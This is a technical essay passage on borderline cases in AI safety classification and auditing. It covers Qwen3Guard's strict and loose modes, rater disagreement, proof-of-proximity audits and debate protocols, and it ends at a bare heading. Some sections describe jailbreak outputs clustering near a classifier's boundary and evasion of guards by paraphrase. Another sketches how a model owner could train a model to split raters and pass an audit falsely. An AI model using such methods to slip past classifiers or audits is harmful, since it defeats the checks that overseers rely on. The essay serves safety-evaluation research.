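The fever answers and their scores were invented, so they can't show how many real texts are borderline. Some evidence comes from Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers from Alibaba that label a user's prompt or an AI model's response as safe, controversial or unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) defines text as unsafe if it is harmful in most situations, safe if it is harmless in most, and controversial if its harmfulness depends on context or would be judged differently in different applications.

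Anyone who needs a yes-or-no verdict can choose strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe, or loose mode, which counts it as safe. The software wrapper that Mozilla.ai describes in *qwen3 guard* rejects controversial text unless the user turns strict mode off.

Qwen3Guard seems to have no successor yet, and *PGuard* (2026), a paper from November, still uses it in strict mode as a baseline. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from another Alibaba team, describes a classifier that gives a confidence score instead of a middle label and lets operators redefine the risk categories without retraining it. Each threshold on such a score settles the borderline cases differently.

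### Where the middle label comes from

The Qwen team had 1.19 million training examples, partly labeled by people and partly by other Qwen models, but few were controversial. The team therefore made the middle label from the other two. It had noticed that doubling the proportion of safe examples in the training data made a classifier more permissive, so that some borderline texts switched from unsafe to safe. The procedure uses this effect:

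1. Divide the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two classifiers on A with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one leans toward "unsafe" and the other toward "safe".
3. Run both on B. Where they agree, the text gets the label they agree on. Where they conflict, it becomes controversial.
4. Exchange the halves and repeat, so that no classifier labels the texts it learned from.
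5. Divide the data again and use a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct labeling errors.

The technical report contradicts itself about step 2. It explains that extra safe examples make a classifier more permissive, but then lists them as the way to train the strict classifier. The explanation is more plausible, and the rest of the procedure works the same way in either case.

The two classifiers resemble two of Fine's sharpenings, except that the Qwen team chose how far apart to set them. The size of the middle category therefore depends partly on that choice, and more extreme proportions would presumably have enlarged it by producing more conflicts.

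Zhao and colleagues do not report what share of the data ended up with the middle label, saying only that such examples were "limited in number" before the procedure. The test results allow a rough estimate of that share.

### Strict and loose scores

Suppose we treat the texts that Qwen3Guard labels safe as clearly good and those it labels unsafe as clearly bad. Strict and loose mode then solve the same promise problem and differ on exactly the controversial texts. Strict mode is the smallest solution and corresponds to the "must reject" rule, while loose mode is the largest and corresponds to the "must accept" rule. This is an interpretation, since the Qwen team does not discuss promise problems.

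The next table compares the two modes of the largest version, which has 8 billion parameters. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 100, combines precision (the share of flagged texts that the benchmark counts as harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags).

| Benchmark | Text judged | Strict F1 | Loose F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | prompts | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | prompts | 68.8 | 81.3 |
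| Aegis | prompts | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | prompts | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| Political topics, in Chinese | prompts | 88.6 | 72.3 |
| RTP-LX, in Arabic | prompts | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| SafeRLHF | responses | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| BeaverTails | responses | 86.6 | 85.5 |
| XSTest | responses | 92.1 | 93.7 |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, reran this version on four text benchmarks in both modes, and all eight scores came within 0.6 points of the originals.

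Which mode does better depends on the benchmark. Strict mode gains 15 points on Aegis and loses 12.5 on OpenAI Moderation, because the people who labeled Aegis tended to count borderline prompts as harmful and those who labeled OpenAI Moderation did not.

The Qwen team's headline result, an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks, uses whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. With a single mode throughout, the average is 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, both slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older classifier. Deployers benefit from the middle label only if they know which policy to apply.

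A classifier with two labels also has to settle these cases, but its users can't see or change how it does so. The Qwen team trained a version of the 4-billion-parameter model without the middle label. It scored 71.1 on ToxicChat, between the three-label version's 66.2 in strict mode and 80.9 in loose mode. On Aegis it scored 86.1, again between the two modes.

The modes differ much less on responses than on prompts. The Qwen team suggests this is because some benchmark designers let doubtful prompts through and rely on the model to answer them safely, while others prefer to block them before the model responds. If so, much of the borderline region for prompts reflects a choice about where in the system to intervene.

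### Estimating the size of the borderline region

The difference between two F1 scores is not the share of borderline texts. If a benchmark counts some controversial texts as harmful and others as harmless, the effects can cancel out, and the two modes may score the same even if the middle category is large. A large difference, however, does require many controversial texts. Let H be the number of harmful texts in a benchmark, N the number that the classifier flags and T the number that it flags correctly. Then

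F1 = 2T / (H + N).

SimpleSafetyTests is the easiest case. All 100 of its prompts are harmful, so the classifier can't raise a false alarm and T = N. The strict score of 99.5 means that it flagged 99 prompts, and the loose score of 97.4 means that it flagged 95, so it must have labeled four prompts controversial and one safe.

The political test set contains 1,412 prompts, 862 of them harmful. With no false alarms, the loose score of 72.3 would require about 488 flagged prompts and the strict score of 88.6 about 686. The difference is 198 prompts, and false alarms would only increase the number needed, so at least about 14 percent of the prompts were controversial. The same calculation gives at least 4 percent for the 4,038 responses on the same topics, half of which are harmful.

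These minimums follow from the published scores, and the true shares may be much higher. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports a comparable figure for a different collection. When its developers relabeled data from many sources under one standard, some labels flipped between safe and unsafe, and they removed the inconsistent samples, about 10 percent of the data.

SimpleSafetyTests also shows that the middle label covers more than vague cases. It consists of 100 requests chosen because almost any AI system should refuse them, yet the classifier labeled four controversial and one safe. All five are clearly bad by human standards, so neither mode solves the promise problem exactly. The middle label marks texts on which two classifiers disagreed, which can happen because one of them is wrong.

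### Vague standards, mistakes and different values

Human raters also disagree for more than one reason. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish mistakes in doing the task, ambiguity in the safety policy and differences in values. They studied 350 conversations with AI models, each rated for safety by 123 people. For each rater, they fitted a small set of rules to predict that person's labels, then compared these with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

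Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the model's response. Other disagreements came from gaps in the policy, which didn't specify whether a model may change the subject instead of refusing, or ask a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers also found differences between groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and the model gently changed the subject. Millennial raters were more likely than older ones to call this unsafe.

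The group examples are only illustrations, since several are based on a single conversation. The researchers also concede that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means deciding whose values it should follow. Five language models, used as raters, labeled responses about drugs and weapons, and each pair disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of them.

Experts disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, the psychiatrists rated eight qualities on five-point scales. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the responses rather than from the raters.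 It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and was 0.19 for severity of potential harm. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor.

A low correlation can also arise because the responses are similar in quality, so these figures alone don't show large disagreements. The individual ratings are more informative. When rating whether a response made the AI's limits clear, one psychiatrist gave a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 responses that the second psychiatrist rated 4, the first rated 163 as 2.

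Jafari and colleagues regard this as a difference in values, and their interviews support that view. A more precise rubric could have made the ratings agree by stating whether a reminder was necessary, but someone would still have had to decide whether it was. The raters also disagreed more about responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.60 points) than about those on ADHD (0.46 points), a statistically significant but modest difference. With only three raters, the study shows that trained experts can disagree in this way, but not how often psychiatrists in general do.

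Promise problems suit only one of these three kinds of disagreement well, the kind caused by a vague policy. The standard then doesn't determine a verdict, so it is reasonable to accept any verdict. If a rater made a mistake, the instance may be clear, and counting it as borderline allows the verifier to get it wrong. Better instructions or more raters would address those mistakes.

Differences in values create another kind of borderline instance. Each psychiatrist may have been certain about the 163 responses, which are borderline only if the designer requires all raters to agree before counting an instance as clear. The verifier may answer anything on borderline instances, so it can then give either psychiatrist's answer, even if neither thinks the question is open. A designer could instead write a separate promise problem for each standard and state which one the verifier follows. Strict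 and loose mode do this crudely, with one setting for all topics.

### Accuracy close to the boundary

Average scores can hide poor performance on difficult texts if most of a benchmark is easy. Wang and colleagues built a test set with more difficult cases. They combined the labels of Qwen3Guard and two other classifiers into five levels of risk, with unanimous verdicts at each end and a "boundary uncertain" level in the middle. The test set's prompts and responses, which all relate to images, are spread evenly over the levels, so the classifiers disagreed on about three-fifths of them.

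The best of their own models assigned the exact level 71.5 percent of the time and came within one level 96.6 percent of the time. It agreed with people less often. Five annotators assigned levels to 600 other instances, and the model matched their most common choice in 59.8 percent of cases.

The annotators also judged which of two instances was riskier. When the model's risk scores, which run from 0 to 100, differed by at least 50 points, the annotators agreed with its ranking in 96.6 percent of pairs. When the scores differed by less than 5 points, the annotators agreed in only 34.4 percent, partly because they could also declare a tie. A monotonicity requirement based on such scores would be reliable for large score differences but would mean little for small ones.

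These texts were difficult because classifiers happened to disagree about them. XSTest comes closer to text written to lie near the boundary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models wrongly reject harmless prompts that contain dangerous-sounding words. Qwen3Guard scores 92 to 94 on responses from this benchmark, but the prompts are borderline only in their wording, and a person can usually see that they are harmless. The score therefore measures errors on clear cases with misleading wording, and is weak evidence of how the model handles texts whose safety is in doubt.

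### When someone aims for the middle

All the shares estimated here come from texts that nobody selected for being controversial. A prover who aims for the middle label can make its share far higher, as with the adversarial batch of fever answers, and in loose mode every text with that label passes.

Some evidence suggests that pressure to pass a classifier moves texts toward the boundary. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) reports that outputs from a test set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, lay closer to a safety classifier's decision boundary than other outputs did. Training the generating model to stay away from the boundary made its outputs less harmful. This remedy requires training the model, so it isn't available to someone who only judges its outputs.

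The Qwen team's own training experiment supports the same conclusion. The team trained a small language model with Qwen3Guard's verdicts as part of the reward, penalizing unsafe answers and refusals and otherwise rewarding helpfulness. Two other models classified its answers to a test set of mostly harmful prompts before and after training. The share classified as unsafe fell from 52.5 to 13.5 percent with a larger Qwen model as the judge, and from 35.3 to 1.9 percent with the classifier WildGuard.

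The model clearly became safer, but WildGuard and the Qwen judge seem to have disagreed about a larger share of the remaining failures. If the Qwen judge also rejected everything that WildGuard rejected, then of the answers the Qwen judge labeled unsafe, WildGuard accepted about 33 percent before training and about 86 percent afterward. The published totals don't establish that the rejections overlapped this way, so the shift is likely but not proven.

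Strict mode removes the direct advantage a prover gets from a controversial label. The prover must then find harmful text that the classifier labels safe, and Zhao and colleagues warn that paraphrasing or obfuscation may produce it. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how hard such text is to find. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the largest Qwen3Guard model was right on 91 percent of prompts from public benchmarks but on only 34 percent of 145 newly written ones.

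## Auditing a model's harmlessness when raters disagree

Qwen3Guard judges one text at a time, but a regulator may want to know how often a model's answers are harmful. The company that owns the model can judge many of its answers, but has a reason to report a low rate. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can check the reported rate while judging far fewer answers than the company does. In the paper's protocol, the company is the prover, the auditor is the verifier, and the instance is the whole model instead of a single answer. The results are theorems, and the paper includes no experiments.

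### Testing how far something is from having a property

Property testing studies algorithms that decide whether a large object has some property after examining only a small part of it. Suppose a table records whether a model's answer to each of 10,000 questions is harmful, and the property is that none are. If one answer is harmful, a tester that reads 100 random entries has a 99 percent chance of missing it. A tester therefore only has to reject tables that are far from having the property, where the distance is the share of entries one would have to change to give the table that property. With a distance threshold of ε = 0.05, it must usually accept a table with no harmful answers and usually reject one with more than 500. Reading 22 random entries is enough to catch a table with more than 500 harmful answers at least two times in three, and it would also be enough for a table of 10 million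 entries with the same share of harmful answers.

Tables with 1 to 500 harmful answers are borderline. In *Contemplations on Testing Graph Properties*, Goldreich (2005) recommends treating property testing as a promise problem. Specifically, property testing is a gap problem in which an instance's score is its distance from the property.

An interactive proof of proximity adds a prover. Goldreich (2026) describes the definition in *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)* as a hybrid of interactive proofs and property testers. For every instance that has the property, some prover can get the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3. If an instance is more than ε away from the property, no prover can get the verifier to accept with probability above 1/3. The verifier still reads only part of the instance, so we can't expect it to reject one that almost has the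 property.

This definition is too strict for an audit because completeness covers only perfect instances. A model that gives three harmful answers in 10,000 has no guarantee of passing. *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation* (Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld, 2004) introduced a tolerant version with two radii, ε_c and ε_f. The verifier must usually accept instances within ε_c of the property and usually reject those farther than ε_f from it. The gap is g = ε_f − ε_c.

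Tolerant testing can require many more queries than standard testing. Ron (2025), in *Let's Try to Be More Tolerant*, describes properties of strings that a standard tester can check with a fixed number of queries, regardless of the string's length, while a tolerant tester needs a number that grows almost in proportion to the length. For a simple rate, such as the share of harmful answers, the increase is much smaller.

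### How the owner proves a rate

The audit uses a distribution of inputs, such as the questions real users ask. Neither the auditor nor the model's owner has a description of this distribution, but the auditor can draw random samples from it. A fixed rule labels the model's answer to each input as harmful or not. The owner claims that a share σ of the answers is harmful, and the distance is the difference between σ and the true share.

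Suppose the owner claims 5 percent, with ε_c = 0.01 and ε_f = 0.05. The auditor must usually accept if the true rate is between 4 and 6 percent, and usually reject if it is above 10 percent. The gap between ε_c and ε_f is 0.04.

Couteau and colleagues first describe a simple protocol for "black-box" sampling, in which nobody can choose which inputs come up:

1. The auditor draws about 1/g² random inputs and sends them to the owner.
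2. The owner runs the model on all of them, judges every answer and returns the labels.
3. The auditor rejects if the share labeled harmful is too far from the claim.
4. The auditor picks about 1/g of the inputs at random, judges those answers independently, and rejects if any of the owner's labels is wrong.

The sample in step 1 is large enough that its true share of harmful answers is probably within g/4 of the population's share. Step 3 allows the reported share to differ from the claimed share by at most ε_c + g/2. If the population's true share differs from the claim by more than ε_f, the owner can pass step 3 only by falsifying more than g/4 of the labels. With g = 0.04, that is more than 1 label in 100, so each random check in step 4 has at least a 1 percent chance of exposing the owner.

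Ignoring constant factors, the owner judges 625 answers and the auditor 25, but the constants raise these numbers substantially. To keep each kind of error below 1/3, the published formula requires 12,425 samples, and a direct calculation gives 179 checks by the auditor. By the standard bound, an auditor working alone would have to judge about 2,240 samples for the same assurance. The owner's help therefore reduces the auditor's judging about twelvefold but increases the number of inputs to collect, which is worthwhile if inputs are cheap and expert judgments are expensive.

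The auditor can also use fewer inputs, only about 1/g, if both sides generate them from random seeds with a public program. Many auditors can then reuse the owner's evaluations. But the result covers only the generated distribution. If the real distribution differs from it by at most τ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the rates on the two distributions differ by at most τ. The protocol does not bound τ, so someone has to do that separately.

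### Why the auditor can't do much less

Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor needs about 1/g evaluations. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers is just acceptable, and a further fraction 1.5g of its answers, chosen at random, are made harmful. The changed model is clearly bad, but its owner can say exactly what an honest owner would have said about the original. The auditor can detect the change only by checking one of the changed answers, and will probably miss them all with far fewer than 1/g checks.

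The honest owner and the auditor provably need about 1/g² evaluations between them. If fewer were enough, one person could play both roles and estimate the rate from less data than such an estimate requires.

With black-box sampling, the auditor must also draw about 1/g² inputs, however many the owner evaluates. The proof compares two populations whose rates differ by 2g, one that should pass and one that should fail. An owner with the failing population can behave as if it had the passing one, so the auditor can distinguish them only by using its own samples, and it needs about 1/g² of them.

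This last bound holds only if the rates stay away from 0 and 1, but a good model's harmful rate should be close to 0. Suppose the owner claims that no answers are harmful and ε_c = 0. The auditor can then draw 75 inputs, judge the answers without help, and reject the model if any answer is harmful. A model with a harmful rate above 4 percent passes at most 5 percent of the time. But a model with a harmful rate of 1 percent fails more than half the time. The test needs few inputs partly because it allows no harmful answers.

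### When the two sides use different raters

So far we have assumed that the owner and the auditor would give every answer the same label. If they hire different people to judge harmfulness, some labels will conflict even when both sides are honest, and an auditor who rejects at the first conflict will reject honest owners.

An answer is borderline if careful raters may disagree about it, and a model is borderline if its rate of harmful answers is between the thresholds, for example 8 percent when the claimed rate is 5 percent. A borderline model may give no borderline answers, if each one is plainly harmful or plainly harmless. Another model may give many disputed answers and still have a rate near 5 percent according to both sides, if the disagreements cancel out. The promise in the tolerant definition concerns the rate. It doesn't allow arbitrary verdicts on disputed answers, because each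 side's evaluator gives every answer a definite score.

As with the fever answers, a dishonest prover can choose the worst borderline instance, here by releasing a model with a 9.9 percent harmful rate and claiming 5 percent. The auditor can prepare for this by choosing the claim and ε_f so that σ + ε_f is the highest tolerable rate. The drawback for honest owners is that only models with rates of at most 6 percent are then guaranteed a good chance of passing. Disputed answers are harder to deal with because they affect whether the auditor can check the rate at all.

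Couteau and colleagues represent the two sides' raters by two functions that score each answer from 0 to 1. The scores may differ in any way on a fraction ρ of the inputs, and by at most γ on the rest. The average disagreement is therefore at most

κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ.

With yes-or-no labels, γ is 0 and κ equals ρ. The disagreement can be systematic, for instance if the auditor's raters are always stricter about drugs. The assumption is therefore weaker than that of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who allow only independent noise.

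The protocol certifies the rate according to the owner's raters, although the auditor can consult only the auditor's own. If the owner-side rate is within ε_c of the claim, the auditor-side rate may be as far away as ε_c + κ. If the owner-side rate is more than ε_f away, the auditor-side rate may be only a little more than ε_f − κ away. The disagreement thus uses up part of the gap at both ends, and the usable gap is

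η = (ε_f − κ) − (ε_c + κ) = g − 2κ.

The auditor checks the owner's figure with a halving procedure that extends one in *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (Aaronson, Gur and colleagues, 2023). The owner reports a total score for the whole sample, then divides the sample in half and reports a total for each half. These two totals must add up to the first. The auditor picks one half at random, the owner divides it the same way, and they continue until one answer is left. If the owner's score for that answer is a and the auditor's rater gives it b, the auditor records a mismatch with probability |a − b|. They repeat the whole procedure many times, and the auditor accepts the figure if at most a fraction g/2 of the runs produce a mismatch.

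The owner must commit to both totals before learning which half the auditor will follow. If the overall total is wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong too, and the same is true at each further split. On average, the mismatch rate is at least as large as the error in the reported share. With g = 0.04 and κ = 0.01, and apart from sampling error, an honest owner produces mismatches in at most 1 percent of runs, while a false claim produces them in at least 3 percent. The auditor sets the threshold halfway between, at 2 percent. If κ = 0.02, an honest owner may also produce 2 percent and a false claim may produce barely more, so the auditor can no longer tell them apart by counting mismatches.

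The number of evaluations grows as g/η² for the auditor and as 1/η² for the owner. For a gap of 0.04, again ignoring constants, the numbers are as follows.

| Average disagreement κ | Usable gap η | Auditor's evaluations | Owner's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 25 | 625 |
| 0.005 | 0.03 | 44 | 1,111 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 0.015 | 0.01 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 0.02 | 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

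The constants matter even more here. For κ = 0.01 and errors of at most about 1/3, the published formulas give about 8,600 evaluations by the auditor and 287,000 by the owner. An auditor estimating the rate directly, without the owner, would need about 8,960, so the protocol saves the auditor almost no evaluations at this gap. By the same formulas, an auditor with the owner's help needs 24g times as many evaluations as one working alone, or about a quarter as many at g = 0.01. The constants come from a proof designed to be short, and a sharper analysis could probably lower them.

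If raters use a scale and often differ by a small amount, the auditor needs fewer evaluations with a variant of the protocol that records a mismatch only when two scores differ by more than γ. In Couteau and colleagues' example, with ρ = 0, γ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the variant reduces the auditor's evaluations about twentyfold, ignoring constant factors. It doesn't help with yes-or-no labels, for which the original protocol is already optimal up to a constant.

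No protocol can recover the guarantee once raters disagree too much. Suppose that g = 0.04 and the owner claims a harmful rate of 0. Two topics each account for 3 percent of the questions, and everyone agrees that all other answers are harmless. The auditor's raters consider the answers on the first topic harmless and those on the second harmful. The owner's raters may consider both sets harmless, which makes the claim true, or both harmful, which makes the true rate 6 percent. In both cases, the two groups of raters disagree on exactly 3 percent of the questions, and the auditor's raters give the same labels. A dishonest owner in the second case can therefore imitate an honest one in the first, and the auditor can't tell them apart even with unlimited evaluations.

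For yes-or-no labels, this argument rules out every protocol when g is less than 2κ. When g equals 2κ, neither the protocol's guarantee nor the impossibility theorem applies. For graded scores, the range of g that neither result covers is slightly wider.

A gap of more than 2κ is a demanding requirement for safety ratings. The language models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of responses about drugs and weapons, so if one rated for the owner and another for the auditor, the gap would have to exceed 20 to 40 percentage points. Raters may disagree much less often about ordinary conversations, since most raise no safety question.

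### Harmlessness and usefulness as rates

Couteau and colleagues treat harmlessness and usefulness as two separate rates in their section on applications. One rule marks each answer as harmful or not, and another marks it as useful or not. Each rate takes one run of the protocol. The parties must fix the judging procedure before they select the audit inputs. If the owner and the auditor may judge answers differently, the version of the protocol for disagreement applies, which has a smaller gap.

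The protocol also works for average ratings. For example, one can turn a rating on a five-star scale into a yes-or-no label by picking a whole number from 1 to 5 at random and asking whether the rating is at least that high. The expected share of "yes" labels is then the average rating divided by 5.

A model that refuses every request would pass an audit of harmlessness alone, so an auditor would normally want to know both how often answers are harmful and how often they are useful. These rates don't determine what share of answers are both useful and harmless. If 5 percent of answers are harmful and 80 percent are useful, that share could be anywhere from 75 to 80 percent. A single rule that marks an answer as "useful and not harmful" would measure it in one run.

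Estimating the harmful rate within a small group of questions takes more evaluations. Suppose medical questions make up 5 percent of all questions, and the auditor wants a gap of 0.04 for the harmful rate among them. As a share of all questions, that gap is about 0.002, so the auditor needs on the order of 500 evaluations and the owner 250,000, unless they can sample medical questions directly. Average disagreement over all questions would also have to stay below about 0.001.

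All these figures are averages over the inputs the auditor sampled. A low rate of harmful answers to ordinary users gives little information about the rate for people who search for prompts that produce such answers. Couteau and colleagues make the same point about robustness, where the protocol certifies how often random changes to the input alter a model's prediction but does not certify that no change can alter it.

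### Training a model to divide the raters

The auditor draws the inputs, so the owner can't submit a favorable selection of answers. But the owner chooses the model and could train it to produce answers that raters dispute. This would raise ρ even if neither side changed its raters, because the scores depend on the answers as well as the raters.

Couteau and colleagues assume that the owner doesn't change the model once the audit begins. They explicitly exclude an owner who changes it after learning the audit inputs, but not one who trained it earlier with the auditor's raters in mind. They also assume a known limit on disagreement. They call this limit a promise on the instance, and the protocol doesn't check it. They don't discuss an owner who deliberately makes this promise false. What follows is an inference from their definitions and proofs.

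Suppose the auditor assumes κ = 0.01, perhaps from experience with an earlier model, and the owner again claims a rate of 5 percent with ε_f = 0.05. The auditor has some protection if its raters call the new model's disputed answers harmful. The soundness proof uses the promise only to show that a bad owner-side rate implies a bad auditor-side rate, so even without the promise, the auditor will usually reject any model whose auditor-side rate is more than ε_f − κ from the claim. In this example, a model that the auditor's raters find harmful more than 9 percent of the time will probably fail, however much the two sides disagree.

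The danger comes from answers that the auditor's raters accept. Suppose the auditor employs laypeople and the owner employs doctors. The model has learned to give careful-sounding fever advice that includes doses only a doctor would recognize as too high. The doctors would call 12 percent of all answers harmful, and the laypeople only 5 percent, so the true disagreement is at least 7 percent instead of the assumed 1 percent. The owner can ignore the doctors and report the labels that laypeople would give. The auditor will then find no mismatches and will probably accept, although the harm rate according to the doctors is above the 10 percent limit. This outcome is consistent with the theorem, because its assumption about disagreement fails here, but the auditor can't detect that failure during the protocol.

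A dishonest owner will misreport what the doctors thought, so to measure the disagreement, the auditor could hire an independent panel of doctors and compare its labels with the laypeople's on random answers from the new model. Even if the two panels agreed on every sampled answer, the auditor would need about 300 answers to be 95 percent confident that they disagree on less than 1 percent of all answers. The auditor would have to repeat this check for each new model, and it covers only the kinds of expertise that the auditor thought to include.

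If the auditor does measure the disagreement correctly, a model that divides the raters makes the audit more expensive or impossible. Couteau and colleagues assume the owner needs a certificate before deploying or selling the model, so making it impossible to audit would hurt the owner. If a regulator instead had to prove that a model is harmful before restricting it, the same disagreement would protect the owner.

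## Debate before judges who give split verdicts

In the audit, every disagreement between raters used up part of the gap. In their work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead treat the share of raters who would give a verdict as a fact. If three raters in four would call a study flawed, a debater can state that share and a verifier can check it by asking raters.

The doubly efficient debate scheme starts from a procedure, a list of plain-language steps that would reliably answer a question if people had time to carry them out. Two AI models argue about what the procedure would conclude, a prover for "yes" and an opponent for "no", and a human verifier picks the winner. The scheme is doubly efficient because an honest debater's computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the procedure, and the verifier does far less work than either debater. The dishonest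 debater may have unlimited computing power. In the original 2018 debate proposal, the honest debater could need it too.

If raters always agree, the verifier needs to ask a human only one question. The prover writes out every step, the opponent points to one that is wrong, and the verifier checks only that one. A false conclusion must rest on at least one false step, so an honest opponent can always find one. But if raters split on a step, it may be neither right nor wrong, which leaves the opponent with no definite error to point to.

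### The promise in the two-thirds rule

To handle split verdicts, Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgment as picking a person at random and recording that person's answer. Each question then has some probability of getting a "yes", and so does the procedure, because its output depends on those answers. The procedure decides a problem if it outputs "yes" with probability above 2/3 on every instance where the right answer is yes, and with probability below 1/3 on every instance where the right answer is no.

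This rule depends on an implicit promise that no instance has a probability of yes from 1/3 to 2/3. If a procedure returns yes with probability 1/2 on even one instance, it doesn't decide any problem, and the theorem about debate doesn't apply to it, even on clear instances. Mathematicians can often design a randomized procedure that has no such instances. For a question such as "Is this plan safe?", there will almost certainly be some, because some plans divide the raters.

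Stating the rule as a gap problem fixes this. An instance's score is the probability that the procedure outputs yes. Instances that score above 2/3 are clearly good and those that score below 1/3 are clearly bad, which leaves a gap of 1/3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't put it this way, but their proof carries over because it deals with one instance at a time. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a computer-checked version of the proof, states the main assumption for a single fixed instance.

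### How the debate runs

Suppose the procedure has T steps, each with a yes-or-no outcome. The debaters go through them in order:

1. The prover states the probability that the step comes out "yes", given the outcomes so far.
2. The prover and the opponent each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part.
3. If the result is at most the stated probability, the outcome is "yes". Otherwise it is "no".
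4. The opponent may stop the debate, and should do so if the stated probability is wrong.

If the opponent stops the debate, the verifier asks many raters that one question. The prover loses if the share who say "yes" is too far from the stated probability, and wins otherwise. If the opponent never stops the debate, the verifier accepts exactly when the last outcome is "yes".

The shared random number keeps the prover from stating an honest probability and then choosing the more convenient outcome. The shared number is uniformly random as long as one side picks its own number uniformly at random, whatever the other side picks.

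In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The procedure is to search the literature, exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. The prover leaves out one study and says that 3/4 of raters would find a clear flaw in it. The opponent stops the debate there, and the verifier asks the raters. If close to 3/4 of them find a clear flaw, the prover wins, even though about a quarter disagree.

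The raters are therefore testing the prover's forecast of how they will split. A study that divides them evenly causes no difficulty, because the prover can forecast 1/2 and the random number then determines whether the review includes the study. Individual steps can be arbitrarily borderline, and the promise applies only to the conclusion of the whole procedure.

Human raters take part only during training. When people later use the system, they trust the prover's output unless the opponent objects, so by then the opponent must have learned to predict what raters would say.

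### Small errors that add up

The verifier asks a limited number of raters, so it can check a stated probability only approximately, and a dishonest prover can misstate every probability slightly. Suppose a procedure asks 1,000 questions and says yes only if every answer is "yes". If each question gets a "yes" with probability 0.998, the procedure says yes about 14 percent of the time, which makes the instance clearly bad. If the prover rounds each probability up to 1, a yes becomes certain. In a procedure with T steps, an error of about 1/T is hard to detect at any one step, but together such errors can reverse the verdict.

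Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with an assumption about the procedure. It is K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of the raters' answers, each by at most δ, always changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than

K · δ.

Every procedure with T steps satisfies this for some K proportional to T, but the theorem saves work only if K is well below the square root of T. Ideally, K stays constant as procedures get longer.

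Their example compares two statistics about a population. Small errors in people's answers barely affect the average, but a single wrong answer changes whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. They argue that computing the second statistic from human judgments is hardly meaningful anyway, since nobody can measure those judgments without small errors. This defense of the assumption is reasonable, but the assumption also excludes the common kind of safety check in which every one of many steps has to be acceptable.

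### The guarantee and its cost

For a K-Lipschitz procedure, the debate has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, and the verifier asks raters a number of questions proportional to K². In the proof, a prover who survives every objection has in effect replaced the real raters with slightly different ones. The Lipschitz condition limits how much this replacement can change the conclusion. That change and the sampling errors together move the thresholds from 2/3 and 1/3 to 3/5 and 2/5. By the formula for repeated runs, a majority vote over 231 debates is enough to reduce the error on a clear instance to 1 percent.

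The number of questions doesn't depend on T, but the constants are enormous. The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up. The verifier rejects a stated probability if it differs from the raters' share by 1/(4d) or more, and it estimates that share from 192 · d² · log 100 answers. At K = 1, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600. A prover who says 75 percent therefore loses if the sample shows 74.8 percent. With natural logarithms, which the proof requires, the number of answers is

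192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

These constants are not optimized. Using Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error would alone reduce the number to about 3.3 million, and the computer-checked version uses different constants. The theorem is mainly about how the number of human answers grows. With the published constants, the verifier may need more human answers for a single objection than it would take to carry out the whole procedure once, unless the procedure asks at least about 20 million questions.

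The next table applies the same formula to procedures that ask 1,001 questions and combine the answers in different ways. The values of K are approximate and follow from the definition.

| How the procedure reaches its conclusion | K | Answers for one objection |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the answer to one randomly chosen question | 1 | 20 million |
| Majority, with 75 percent of raters saying "yes" to each question | 3.5 | 240 million |
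| Majority, with raters split almost evenly on each question | 25 | 12 billion |
| Requires every answer to be "yes", and all raters say "yes" | 1,001 | 20 trillion |

The two middle rows use the same rule and differ only in how the raters split. If a prover can steer the procedure toward questions that divide people, checking an objection would take about 50 times as much work. The designer also has to choose K before the debate starts, without knowing how evenly the raters will split.

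The narrow tolerance is a problem for honest provers too. At K = 1, the proof assumes their estimates are within 1/1,200 of the true share. If an honest prover learned to predict a group of raters of whom 75 percent see a flaw, but the verifier asks a group of whom 74 percent do, the prover will almost certainly lose once the opponent objects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debaters with only approximate knowledge of human judgment would be good enough.

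### What happens to borderline instances

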